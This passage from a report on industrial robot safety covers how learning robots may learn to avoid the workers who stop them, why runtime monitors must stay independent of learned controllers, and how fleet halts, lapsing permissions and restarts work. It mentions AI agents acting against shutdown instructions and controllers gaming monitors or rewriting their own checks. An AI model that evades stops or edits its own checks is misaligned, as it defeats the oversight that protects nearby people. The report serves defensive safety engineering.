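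The game gives a good reason to build uncertainty into a machine's objectives. It is a poor basis for an emergency stop, though, because a stop has to work regardless of what the machine calculates about the person pressing it.

### Robots that learn from interventions by design

Researchers train some laboratory robots to avoid human interventions. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) assigns a reward of −1 to the step before each intervention and 0 to every other step. The idea is that people often notice a mistake more easily than they can correct it, so the timing of an intervention may be more useful than the correction. The method worked on simulated tasks and a real robot arm. The paper also describes an earlier navigation robot that learned to predict where its user would halt it and to avoid those places, much as the picking robot avoids aisle 7.

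The safety of training a robot on human interventions depends on why people intervene. Luo and colleagues assume that people intervene more often when the robot acts badly. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports that eight people who supervised a simulated robot tended to intervene when its progress stalled. A robot that loses points for such interventions learns to keep moving, even near a person, when safety may require it to stop.

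Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, use interventions more cautiously. Their robot hand learns to predict when its operator will take over, and uses the prediction to avoid those situations. They keep the prediction out of the robot's estimates of what its actions are worth, so that the operator's habits do not directly distort them. At the end of training on a drawer-opening task, the operator controlled 1.8% of steps, compared with 11.3% for a version without the prediction. In later tests without human help, the robot succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with 15 of 20 for the other version.

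So the robot needed less help because it did the task better. But Yin and colleagues used one operator, who took over only when the hand was about to drop something or leave its workspace. In a factory, where a dozen people stop robots for different reasons, a fall in interventions would be much harder to interpret.

### Which results apply to production machines

Most production machines do not learn from their stops. A stop does not change how a machine with a fixed program or a frozen model makes its next trip, so it does not matter whether Q-learning or Sarsa trained the model. The off-switch game is even further from present practice, because it concerns a machine that can reason about its own switch. AI software agents have sometimes acted against shutdown or monitoring instructions, but this is not evidence that factory robots do the same.

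Stops can influence a machine even if nobody thinks of it as learning from them. Suppose a route planner averages past travel times. Aisle 7 takes 60 seconds and aisle 3 takes 80, but on one trip in 20 someone stops the robot at a blind corner in aisle 7, and the reset takes ten minutes. The average for aisle 7 rises to 90 seconds, so the planner sends the robots through aisle 3. That may be sensible, but it also ends the stops in aisle 7, and the plant's statistics then look as if somebody had fixed the corner.

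The results on safe interruptibility would be directly relevant to fleet retraining if the manufacturer rewarded items per hour and trained on logs that included stopped trips. Stops by cautious workers at one plant could then change how robots behave at a thousand others.

A manufacturer that excludes stops from training can still let them shape the machine's behaviour when it chooses which model to release. If it tries twenty versions and releases the one that workers stopped least, it is doing by hand roughly what evolution strategies do. That version may be the safest, or it may be the best at avoiding people with stop controls.

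### How to handle stops in training

Manufacturers should exclude stop events from training or correct for them. Both require a log of what the controller commanded, what the machine did and why someone stopped it. The right treatment depends on the reason:

| Reason for the stop | Treatment in training |
|---|---|
| Lunch break, cleaning or a fault on another machine | Leave out the interrupted steps, or value them as if the robot's own choice had gone ahead |
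| The robot came too close to someone | Keep the steps, and deduct points for every close approach, whether or not anyone pressed the button |
| The robot had stalled | Treat it as a fault in the robot's work, separately from safety |
| Planned shutdown | Let the robot learn to prepare for it |
| Unknown | Leave it out of training, and have a person investigate |

In aisle 7, leaving out stops for lunch breaks makes normal speed worth 10 points again. If the worker was pressing the button because the robot passed too close, the manufacturer could deduct 3 points for a close pass at normal speed and 6 for a hurried one. Normal speed is then worth 7 points, hurrying 3, and keeping well away from the worker 8. The robot still learns to keep its distance, but now from everyone, including a visitor who has no stop control.

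The learned controller must also be unable to change the stop circuit, its limits, the log of stops or the rules for using that log in training. Wang and colleagues likewise argue that when a machine can edit its own training, a check on those edits protects nobody if the machine can rewrite the check.

Putting the emergency stop on separate hardware keeps a learned controller from blocking it, but the controller can still learn to avoid the person who uses it. A plant can test for this by sending the robot past the worker who stops it most often, and then past someone who has never stopped it, on the same route with the same load. If the robot slows down or keeps its distance only around the first person, it has learned to avoid being stopped, which does not make the second person any safer.

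## Automatic stops that do not depend on the learned controller

A person with a stop control may notice a danger too late, and a robot whose training includes the times it was stopped can learn to avoid that person. A runtime monitor can act within a fraction of a second at any hour, and it doesn't require knowledge of how the learned controller works. It keeps these advantages only if the learned controller cannot interfere with it.

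### What independence requires

A stop is independent of the learned controller if nothing that controller does, or fails to do, can prevent, delay or weaken the stop. That requires separation in five places:

- **Hardware.** The monitor runs on its own processor, so a crash or overload of the main computer cannot slow it down.
- **Sensors.** The monitor measures position, speed and distance itself.
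- **Power.** The monitor has its own supply, and losing that supply stops the machine.
- **Code.** The monitor shares no software with the learned controller, including any trained model.
- **Write access.** The learned controller cannot change the monitor's program, limits or logs.

Process plants have long used separate protection of this kind. Slides from ISA (2024), the automation engineers' society, show a pressure vessel protected by pressure sensors, a safety controller and a shutdown valve. If these are separate from the plant's ordinary controls, engineers can replace the computer that runs the process without changing the protection.

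The Siemens humanoid does not meet this definition, because its stop command has to pass through the computer that runs the walking software. An independent stop also doesn't help if somebody turns it off, as Uber did with Volvo's automatic braking before the Tempe crash.

The ban on write access must also cover indirect routes. If a monitor relies on the learned controller's estimate of the load's weight, a retrained model that underestimates the weight changes the monitor's settings without writing to the file that contains them.

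### How a shared camera or model defeats it

Suppose the learned controller and the monitor each miss a person once in 1,000 approaches. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same person once in a million. But if 5% of the misses have a common cause, such as low sun shining into a camera that both use, they miss together at a rate of about

0.05 × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁵

That is once in 20,000 approaches, or 50 times as often. Engineers call the 5% a beta factor. It could be far higher with a single shared camera, because a dirty lens blinds every system that uses that camera.

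A second camera does not solve the problem if both cameras feed copies of the same neural network. If the training pictures showed nobody crouching under a tarpaulin, both copies may miss a worker crouching under one. A fleet update can also give both copies the same new blind spot overnight.

Networks built by different teams can share weaknesses too. The main international guidance on AI in safety systems is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). TR 5469 warns that an input altered to fool one network generally fools networks with other architectures as well. It suggests several ways to make two systems fail differently, including using separate teams, labelling rules, training data and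 kinds of sensor. A laser scanner next to a camera is therefore likely to be more useful than a second camera.

### Runtime assurance, step by step

Runtime assurance is a way to use a controller that nobody has shown to be safe. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new control software on running systems. It has four parts: an untrusted controller, a runtime monitor, a fallback controller and a switching rule. Many times a second, they go through this cycle:

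1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as "continue at this speed".
2. The monitor measures the machine's position and speed with its own sensors.
3. It calculates where the machine could end up if it carried out the command for one more cycle and the fallback controller then took over.
4. If the fallback could still bring the machine to rest within the safe operating envelope, the command goes through.
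5. If not, the fallback takes over immediately.

The argument for its safety works like a proof by induction. The machine starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe, and the monitor allows only commands that lead to another such state. The machine therefore stays within those states whatever the learned controller proposes, even if the controller is badly trained or changes every day, provided that the sensors and fallback work and the monitor's calculation is correct.

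The switching rule also has to set when the learned controller regains control. If this happens as soon as the machine has slowed a little, the learned controller may push it to the limit again, and the machine will move jerkily as control switches back and forth.

Another option in TR 5469 is a "safety cage", which limits the learned controller's commands to an allowed range without switching it off. The cage has to allow for inertia, because a heavy machine keeps moving after its command changes. Limits that are too simple also stop the controller from using what it has learned. For example, capping a cart at walking pace makes it easier to protect, but a controller that has learned when it can safely go faster can no longer do so.

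### A braking example

A warehouse cart travels at 1 m/s towards a line it must not cross. It can brake at 2 m/s², and 0.1 seconds pass between the monitor's decision and the start of braking. With v for speed, t for delay and a for braking, the cart needs

d = v × t + v² / (2 × a) = 1 × 0.1 + 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.35 m

The monitor must therefore act 0.35 m before the line.

If an update makes the cart 20% faster, the monitor measures the new speed of 1.2 m/s, puts it into the formula and acts 0.48 m before the line. Unlike a light curtain bolted to the floor, the monitor recalculates the distance every cycle, so the learned controller can change its speed, route or order of work without anyone adjusting the monitor.

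The monitor uses assumed values for the braking and the delay rather than measuring them. If the cart weighs 100 kg and its brakes supply a fixed force, adding a 100 kg load halves the braking to 1 m/s², and the cart needs 0.6 m to stop. If the monitor still acts 0.35 m from the line, the cart crosses the line at about 0.7 m/s and stops 0.25 m beyond it.

| What differs from the monitor's assumptions | Distance the cart needs | Overshoot if the monitor acts at 0.35 m |
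|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 m | None |
| A heavier load halves the braking | 0.60 m | 0.25 m |
| The monitor shares a busy computer, and the delay grows to 0.3 s | 0.55 m | 0.20 m |
| The cart accelerates at 3 m/s² during the delay | 0.54 m | 0.19 m |

The learned controller still has control during the 0.1-second delay and may be speeding the cart up. In that case, shown in the last row, the cart reaches 1.3 m/s before it begins to brake. The monitor has to be designed for the worst command the controller could send in that time, or a separate circuit has to limit the acceleration.

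A learned controller can also invalidate the monitor's assumptions without having access to the monitor. For example, it may learn to carry two bins at once to save trips, which doubles the load. The designer can set the monitor to assume the heaviest possible load at all times, but this requires more space in every aisle. Alternatively, a separate scale can weigh the load, and the monitor can limit a heavy cart to 0.74 m/s, a speed at which it can still stop within 0.35 m. The monitor can also measure how hard the cart brakes at ordinary stops to check whether the assumed braking rate is correct. If a cart brakes at only 1.5 m/s² on a wet floor, it should not travel at full speed.

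### When the learned controller leans on the monitor

If a cart is rewarded only for speed, the quickest way to approach a shelf may be to drive at it and let the fallback brake. Suppose the monitor and fallback together fail once in 100,000 interventions. At one intervention per eight-hour shift, that is 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. At a hundred per shift, the rate rises to 1.25 × 10⁻⁴, or one failure every 8,000 hours, even though the monitor and fallback are as reliable per intervention as before.

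A cart that learns to avoid the monitor's interventions usually does what its owner wants, because it avoids them by staying inside the envelope. But if the scanner has a blind spot behind one pillar, the monitor never interrupts trips past that pillar, and the cart may learn to prefer that route. The plant should record where the monitor intervenes, and investigate a sudden fall in interventions as well as a rise.

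### Detecting a departure from the audited version

A limit monitor reacts only when the machine is about to leave its envelope, so it misses even a complete change in behaviour that stays inside. Catching such a change requires a change detector, which compares the machine's behaviour with records of the audited version.

One widely used method is the cumulative sum test, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. For the palletising robot, the test could use the arm's top speed on each box. Suppose the audited version averaged 1.0 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s. After each box, the detector updates a running score S:

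new S = max(0, old S + z − k)

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which this box's speed exceeded the audited average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, usually 0.5. While the robot behaves as before, the score keeps falling back towards zero. If the speed has risen, the small excesses add up, and the detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

The weekend update raised the robot's speed by 20%, which is four standard deviations. Each box then adds about 3.5 to the score, so the score passes the alarm threshold of 10 after about three boxes, or 15 seconds. The operator was uneasy about the same change but had no measurement to show her supervisor.

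Smaller changes take longer to detect. The threshold sets the balance between detection delay and false alarms, here for a rise of 5% and one box every five seconds:

| Threshold | Average time to detect the 5% rise | Average time between false alarms if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 boxes, about 50 seconds | 940 boxes, about 1.3 hours |
| 10 | 20 boxes, under 2 minutes | 141,000 boxes, about 8 days |
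| 15 | 30 boxes, about 2.5 minutes | 21 million boxes, over 3 years |

On these approximate figures, an extra 50 seconds of delay is worthwhile because it reduces false alarms from about one an hour to one every eight days. The figures assume that each box's speed is independent of the previous box's. Real boxes come in batches, so false alarms would be more frequent. A detector that watches a hundred unrelated quantities at a threshold of 10 would also raise a false alarm about every two hours.

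Even a perfectly tuned detector cannot distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. If the robot learns a smoother path that keeps it further from people, its measurements will differ from the audited ones, just as they would after a harmful change. A fleet with nightly updates could set off the detector every morning. This is a reason to respond to its alarms with a check or a lower speed limit, and to reserve an immediate stop for the limit monitor. Two minutes is also far too slow to protect somebody in the arm's path.

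The controller has to be compared with its audited version, not with last week's version. If the manufacturer resets the baseline after every update, many small changes can add up to a large one without triggering an alarm. Gao and colleagues distinguish between validating new weights, releasing them and activating them on a robot. The best time for the comparison is before activation, when the manufacturer can run both versions on the same recorded inputs before the new one moves a robot's arm.

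A detector can also monitor the learned controller's inputs. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British network of safety engineers, lists tolerating inputs unlike those in training among its objectives for autonomous systems. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor for road vehicles that detects when an AI component has failed without reporting an error and then triggers a safe state. Such failures are common enough to matter, because classifiers can give wrong answers with high confidence.

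But watching inputs misses some dangerous changes. TR 5469 gives the example of a model that uses a distance sensor to determine how close an operator may come. If somebody speeds up the machine, the sensor readings look the same, but the distance that used to be safe is now too short.

Keeping both misses and false alarms low is hard with a learned monitor. The humanoid's stoppability monitor, for example, wrongly flagged 30% of safe moments. The cart's monitor has an easier task, because a formula with three numbers describes the cart's braking well.

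### What the standards allow

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect a safety function, which brings a machine to a safe state or keeps it there. The factory examples below are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Factory example | Learning after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety system | A camera model stops a press when it recognises a hand | No |
| B | A tool for developing the safety system | A program helps engineers write the monitor | No |
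| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A path planner makes the light curtain trip more often | No |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it has no effect on it | A path planner that cannot influence the stop in any way | Possible |

On a strict reading, almost any learned controller that can run into its limits belongs in level C, where it is not allowed to learn after delivery, even if having an independent monitor seems to put the robot in level D. The document's example for level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system, and a cart that relies on its monitor changes that demand. A manufacturer who wants level D would have to show that learning cannot increase the number of interventions, for example by capping them and freezing the controller when it reaches the cap.

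The text is less strict elsewhere. It says that engineers consider systems that change their own behaviour "very carefully" before using them at levels A to C, but does not ban them. It also distinguishes a robot that adjusts its own weights from regular updates made through a managed process. For planned changes, it suggests writing a protocol during development, specifying what triggers a change and how to respond.

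TR 5469 contains no binding requirements, but the safety specialist Ladkin points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) that courts may still treat such documents as evidence of good practice. Ladkin also argues that TR 5469's description of AI does not fit adaptive control, in which the learned controller commands the machine directly. NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network of this kind. Ladkin wants the safety function placed between the learned controller and the motors.

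He is right about where it belongs, but his criticism applies less well to the published text. The passages he quotes describe an "algorithm" that consults a "model", while the published version refers to a model and its parameters. It also has a diagram that puts a safety check between an intelligent controller and its output, which is close to what he asks for.

A successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will go further by setting requirements. Part 1 covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. Part 2 offers guidance, according to the page of the same name from DIN's British counterpart, BSI. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples and was still a committee draft when voting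 on it closed on 11 April 2026.

IEC 61508, the older standard on which much of functional safety rests, does not rule out AI, although it is often said to. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, reports more accurately that the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and takes no position at SIL 1. Even this is broader than the entry in the standard, which concerns AI used to correct faults. A designer may still use a technique marked "not recommended" if they can justify the choice to the assessor. The committee is reviewing that entry and another on systems that reconfigure themselves while running.

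The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 specifies safety functions for industrial robots, such as speed limits and monitored standstill, and how reliable they must be. It relies on ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 to calculate that reliability. Their methods work for the cart's monitor, whose parts have known failure rates, but not for trained weights.

### May a learned component perform a safety function?

The case for allowing learned safety functions starts with the limits of conventional sensors. A light curtain cannot tell a person from a pallet, so the robot either stops for both or needs a fence. A scanner at ankle height detects a worker's feet but not the head and arms leaning into the robot's path. A camera with a trained model can tell people from pallets and detect the head and arms too. EU machinery law already accepts learned safety functions, provided an outside assessor checks those with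 self-evolving behaviour.

Supporters can also point out that a frozen model is testable. TR 5469 notes that existing standards define how a person must be detected in measurable terms, such as the number of pixels that must register, regardless of the software. A tester can then calculate how many trials are needed from the machine's maximum allowed failure rate. If a person steps into the robot's path once every 100 hours, a limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour allows one miss in 10,000 approaches. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 approaches without a miss, which is a lot of testing but possible. If a person steps into the path every hour, the test needs about 3 million approaches without a miss.

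Companies are preparing for such assessments. *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (Dotson, 2026) describes a safety framework that includes external cameras and AI agents that adjust a robot's behaviour. Nvidia's inspection laboratory will help customers prepare for certification by outside bodies, and Agility Robotics is the first user. This preparation does not guarantee certification, and the announcement gives no failure rate.

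Opponents reply that nobody can fully specify what the model has to recognise. "Detect every person", for example, doesn't spell out that a person may be in a wheelchair or carrying a large sheet of cardboard. A test of 30,000 approaches covers only the kinds of people and clothing that the testers thought to include. The usual methods for checking safety software don't help much either, because they depend on analysing its internal structure. Ladkin describes statistical testing as a possible alternative that remains controversial for safety software.

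Retraining makes this worse. Ladkin cites research showing that some networks reach different decisions when trained on the same data in a different order. Two versions of a person detector could therefore have the same data, design and average score yet miss different people, so each version would need its own 30,000 approaches.

Learned robot controllers also fall far short of industrial requirements in general. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 general-purpose robot models against 149 criteria, including safety and real-time operation, and even the best met only a fraction of them. A language model helped with the 48,276 individual judgements, and the survey graded conservatively, so the scores may be somewhat harsh. The survey covered models that move robots, not detectors that stop them, but it gives little support for letting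 one model do both.

Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear whether the learned component can only add stops or can also prevent them. Suppose a conventional scanner misses one person in 10,000 and a learned camera misses one in 100. If either can stop the robot and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same person once in a million approaches, 100 times less often than the scanner alone. If the camera replaces the scanner, the robot misses one person in 100, 100 times more often than with the scanner alone.

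A learned component that can only add stops should be acceptable on most machines, even without a certified failure rate. It will cause some nuisance stops, which matter more on a humanoid or on an arm holding a load over a walkway. The plant must also keep the scanner, even after two years without an incident.

The commercial appeal lies mostly in the other use, where the robot may run faster or work without a fence when the camera detects nobody nearby. If the detector misses someone, the robot can injure them. For that use, the opponents have the better argument so far, except in the case of a frozen detector with a narrow task, a tested failure rate and no updates without a new assessment. This exception does not cover a detector that keeps learning on the job, because after its first update it is no longer the version that was tested.

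### Hazards that no limit on movement captures

The cart's monitor knows about position, speed and braking. A machine can stay within all of its limits and still do serious harm.

An arm that picks up a cutting blade instead of a suction cup may follow exactly the approved path at the approved speed. A robot that fetches acid instead of water moves perhaps 30 cm further along the shelf, but when it adds the acid to a tank containing bleach, the mixture gives off chlorine gas. Other actions cause harm only later. A cart that keeps leaving pallets in front of a fire door never comes near anyone, but it puts people in danger when they need the door. A robot that stacks heavy boxes on weak ones may finish its shift hours before the stack falls.

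Each of these needs its own check. An electronic tag can identify the tool, and the arm's drives can stay locked until the tag matches the job. A barcode reader can keep the tank's valve closed unless the right drum is connected. A sensor can monitor the floor in front of the fire door. These are ordinary interlocks and can be as independent of the learned controller as the braking monitor, but somebody has to think of the hazard first. That was easier when an engineer wrote the robot's program and could list every tool and drum it would ever use.

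A change detector can help with hazards that nobody listed, if it records choices as well as movements. If a robot has used the same three tools for two years and now reaches for a fourth, it is no longer behaving as it did when audited, even if it moves slowly. The detector cannot distinguish a blade from a softer gripper, so a person still has to check the new tool before the robot uses it.

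## What to halt, and who may restart

An emergency stop halts a machine's motion but doesn't remove the cause of that motion. If the palletising robot has learned a dangerous path, it will follow that path again once someone releases the button and presses start. To prevent this, someone has to halt the task, the learning process, the installed version or the model that the robot shares with a fleet.

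| What someone halts | What that does | What it leaves running | How fast it acts | Who is placed to order it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Brings the machine to rest | The queue of jobs, the learning process and every other machine | About a second or less for most arms | Anyone beside the machine, or a runtime monitor |
| Task | Withdraws the current job | The same controller, which can start another job | Seconds to minutes | Shift supervisor, or the software that assigns jobs |
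| Learning process | Freezes what the machine has learned | Everything it learned before the freeze | At once on the machine, at the next retraining for a fleet | Safety officer for one machine, manufacturer for a fleet |
| Installed version | Blocks or replaces the controller on one machine | The same version elsewhere, and the training that produced it | Minutes, if the plant stores a tested older version | Safety officer, with the manufacturer's help |
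| Shared model | Withdraws the model from every machine | Machines that are offline, and copies in other products | Seconds to send, hours or days to complete | Manufacturer |

### Halting the task or the learning

Halting a task can take many seconds. VDA 5050, the German car industry association's interface between mobile robots and the software that directs them, divides each route into a released part and a planned part (VDA, 2026). The robot stops at the end of the released part unless the software releases more. Because wireless messages can get lost, the software can't take back a released part, and VDA considers cancelling the whole job unreliable too. A cart with 30 metres of released route, travelling at 1.5 metres per second, could keep going for 20 seconds after someone cancels its job. Releasing 6 metres at a time would cut this to 4 seconds, but the cart would halt whenever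 the next message came late.

When a cancellation arrives, the robot still finishes any action it cannot interrupt. It is then ready for new jobs, so unlike an emergency stop, a cancellation does not latch.

A robot may also carry out old commands after a pause. If it has three movements in its queue when someone halts it, it may make them on release, even if a person is now standing in the way. The robot navigation system in *NavGPT-3* (2026) prevents this by numbering each permission to move. Every command carries the number of the permission it was issued under, and a halt changes the current number, so the robot ignores commands with the old one. The robot can move again only after the stop has been cleared and it has fresh information about its surroundings and a new permission.

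Freezing the learning process keeps the robot from changing while people investigate, without interrupting production, but it doesn't affect how the robot moves today. Learning also has to be frozen whenever the plant returns to an older version. If the plant only restores version 41, the robot may keep sending data to the manufacturer, and next weekend's version 43 could bring the fast path back. The plant can refuse to install version 43, but only the manufacturer can change how that version is trained.

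### Halting a whole fleet

The manufacturer is often the only one who can tell that a fault lies in a shared model. A fault that appears three times a day across 1,000 robots appears only about once every 67 days at a plant running five of them day and night, and the plant will probably treat it as an oddity. But even the manufacturer may be unable to reach every copy of the model. Kube and colleagues describe general-purpose robot models that adapt to different robot bodies with little retraining, so several manufacturers could build on the same faulty model.

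Halting everything at once can create a new emergency. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped working in Wuhan, some of them in the middle of traffic. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reports that passengers were stuck for up to 90 minutes. Some couldn't open the doors, and others were afraid to get out. This was a malfunction, but a deliberate order to freeze could have stranded them too.

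Waymo had more warning when heavy rain flooded San Francisco in November 2026. It tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). One car still blocked a flooded intersection, and another was out of action elsewhere.

If each of 1,000 factory robots spends 5% of its time holding a load over a walkway, a sudden freeze leaves about 50 loads hanging, some in plants with nobody on duty. The manufacturer should normally stop distributing the new version first, which interrupts nobody's work. It can then tell the robots to finish their current jobs and accept no new ones. If the fault could injure someone within minutes, the robots should go to their safe states at once, and the manufacturer must warn the plants that loads may be hanging.

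### Permission that lapses

All these halts depend on somebody giving an order. The alternative is to let the machine run only while certain conditions hold:

permission to run = (approved version) AND (measured behaviour within limits) AND (approval still in date)

If any condition fails, permission ends without anyone having to press a button or prove danger. This would fill the gap in the law, under which an unaudited change is not in itself a reason to stop.

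*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), the proposal that preceded ARC-2, ties each permission to one robot, one kind of task and one site. A robot with permission to stack boxes in one hall needs separate permission to stack them in the next. The proposal also limits a robot's autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 5, according to how the robot learns. Robots with frozen models or individually approved updates can reach level 4, and robots that learn on site can reach level 3. Fleet learning limits a robot to level 2, at which people supervise its tasks, unless each site approves the updates. If a robot no longer meets the conditions of its permission, the permission is suspended and the robot drops one level, without a human decision.

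The conditions can't require an exact match in everything. In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026) tested a similar scheme on a simulated 30-tonne excavator, whose joints always drifted slightly between approval and the start of a movement. Requiring an exact match would have blocked all 52 delayed starts in one set of tests, so they allowed a small tolerance. A machine that tunes itself all day needs a similar tolerance for its settings.

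*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a paper about software agents, gives each permission two separate limits instead of a single tolerance. One is a list of the kinds of change the permission can survive, and the other is a fixed ceiling on what the agent may do. A change that is not on the list suspends the permission even if the agent stays below the ceiling. For a robot, the list might include a new grip force but not a new tool, so picking up an unfamiliar tool would suspend its permission even at an approved speed. Good results may let the agent do more below the ceiling, but only a new approval can raise the ceiling.

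### When permission ends in the middle of an action

A robot can't undo half a lift the way a bank can reverse a half-finished payment. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, an article in the trade magazine Automation World, argues that industrial teams must therefore approve in advance the ways a machine may exit an action it no longer has permission to finish. Some of these exits may already exist. PackML and ISA-88, standards for packaging machines and batch processes, define states such as "held" and "aborted", but Gill-Lakhowal advises checking which actions they cover.

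Losing permission also differs from a fault or a hazard, because a safe action can be unauthorised. A robot arm that gently lowers a box onto a pallet in the wrong hall endangers nobody, so it has time to put the box down before stopping.

The excavator simulation shows how much the choice of exit matters. Heydari Shahna and colleagues withdrew permission to dump soil at a site while the excavator was on its way there or dumping. When the software checked permission only at the start, up to 1.23 cubic metres landed on the closed site. When it checked every 10 milliseconds and used a planned stop that curled the bucket back, at most 0.33 cubic metres landed there, and none did if permission ended before dumping began.

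Freezing the excavator's planned movement instead let even less soil fall, at most 0.24 cubic metres. But freezing it mid-swing made the loaded arm swing back by up to 25 degrees and take up to 6.3 seconds to settle, compared with 2.1 seconds for the planned stop. The best way to stop therefore depends on what the machine is doing. The simulation paused the excavator while the computer worked out each stop, typically for 142 milliseconds, whereas a real excavator would have kept moving.

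Eide and Holt propose a fixed sequence for any exception: the robot secures what it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits. In ARC-2 they add a deadline for a qualified person to take over, after which the robot makes a controlled stop. A danger such as a collision can still trigger an immediate stop.

The controller that carries out an exit may be the one that has just lost its permission. If version 42 lost permission for moving too fast, it shouldn't be the one to put the box down. A frozen fallback controller should do that and discard whatever the robot was about to do next. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a remotely operated robot that works this way when its operator keeps pushing towards a protected object. The arm returns to a known starting pose, the software drops the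 operator's last command, and the robot stays paused until the operator authorises it again.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing exits by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing what the machine does with the approved plan. The plant should also record how quickly a withdrawal reaches the motors, and who approved the exit. Random tests can find problem moments that nobody suspected, but finding a brief one can take many tests. Suppose the palletising robot handles a box every five seconds and drops it if permission ends during the 0.1 seconds in which its suction cups change their grip. That is 2% of the cycle, so it takes about 150 random withdrawals to have a 95% chance of hitting that interval at least once.

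### Does this turn paperwork faults into production stops?

A drawback is that a machine could now stop because somebody mistyped a version number. Suppose a plant has 40 robots, updates each of them on 250 nights a year, and gets one record in 200 wrong. That makes 50 needless stops a year, about one a week. If each lasts an hour, the plant loses only 50 of its 80,000 robot-hours a year (at 2,000 hours per robot). But an error in a shared list could halt all 40 robots at once, and staff who see a harmless stop every week will look for a way round the check. Zhang and Zhang similarly warn that people asked for permission too often grow tired of the requests.

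The best way to keep a clerical error from stopping production is to check the paperwork before the new version takes over. The plant can leave version 41 running until version 42's approval is complete, so an error delays only the update. This doesn't help with a machine that changes its own weights while it works.

A plant can also match the response to the failure. If only a signature is missing and every measurement is normal, the robot could finish the shift at a lower speed. This grace period needs a fixed end, or it will become permanent. If the robot's stopping time exceeds the limit, it should leave its current action through the next approved exit.

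Some paperwork faults are also real faults. If the record lists version 41 but the robot runs version 42, nobody knows whether the light curtain is in the right place. Eide and Holt note that false monitoring signals could also force dangerous stops. They leave open whether withdrawing permission is itself a safety function that needs a certified level of reliability. Withdrawing permission should count as a safety function wherever people rely on it for protection.

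### Going back to the last audited version

When a new version misbehaves, it is reasonable to restore the last one that passed an audit if the plant has kept that version complete, including its settings and stored skills, and if the machine still has the tools, surroundings and data for which the auditor approved it.

Returning to an earlier software version fails when the equipment it was built for has changed. If the plant fitted a heavier gripper along with version 42, version 41 will calculate braking for the lighter one. If a new distance sensor reports millimetres and version 41 reads them as centimetres, a person 80 centimetres away produces a reading of 800, which version 41 treats as eight metres. Returning to the old version also brings back any dangerous fault that the update repaired.

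Under Eide and Holt's proposed rule for changed surroundings, neither version 41 nor version 42 may run in the plant if its aisles have since been narrowed, and the robot has to wait for a new assessment.

The best-documented case of a harmful return to older software comes from the stock market, though it involved fixed software rather than a learning machine. Knight Capital, a large American broker, used an automated router to send customers' orders to the exchanges. In July 2012 the company installed new code for a trading programme due to begin on 1 August. According to a 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

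The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. In 2005 it had moved the code that counted completed shares, without retesting Power Peg. When flagged orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg started and kept sending orders to the market because the function no longer registered that the customers' orders were complete.

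Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The incoming orders still carried the flag, so they activated Power Peg on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. The SEC did not estimate how much of this loss came from removing the new code. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

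Removing the new code restored the earlier software but did not change the incoming orders. The same would happen if a plant restored version 41 and kept the new sensor. Knight also tried to repair the router while it was still trading. It had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and the SEC concluded that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. In a factory, people should halt the motion before they change the version. Whenever they install an update, they should also test the rollback by running the old version on the current tools and data.

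Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". The e-mails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. If a server's permission to trade had lapsed when its software version differed from the approved one, the mismatched server would have stayed out of the market until somebody checked it.

### Who should decide on a restart

Because releasing the button brings back the same controller, a plant also needs restart authority, the right to decide that a stopped machine may run again and on what conditions. Who should have it depends on why the machine stopped:

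| Why the machine stopped | Who should decide | Evidence for a restart |
|---|---|---|
| A known cause outside the controller, such as a fallen box | Shift supervisor | The cause is gone and nobody is inside |
| A movement that nobody can explain | Safety officer | A recording of the movement, the version number and a repeat of the situation with nobody in reach |
| An unapproved version, or measurements outside the limits | Safety officer, with data from the manufacturer | New stopping times and safety distances for this site |
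| A fault in a shared model | Manufacturer for the model, each plant for its own machines | Tests of the corrected model, then a check on site |
| A serious injury | Someone outside the plant | A new assessment |

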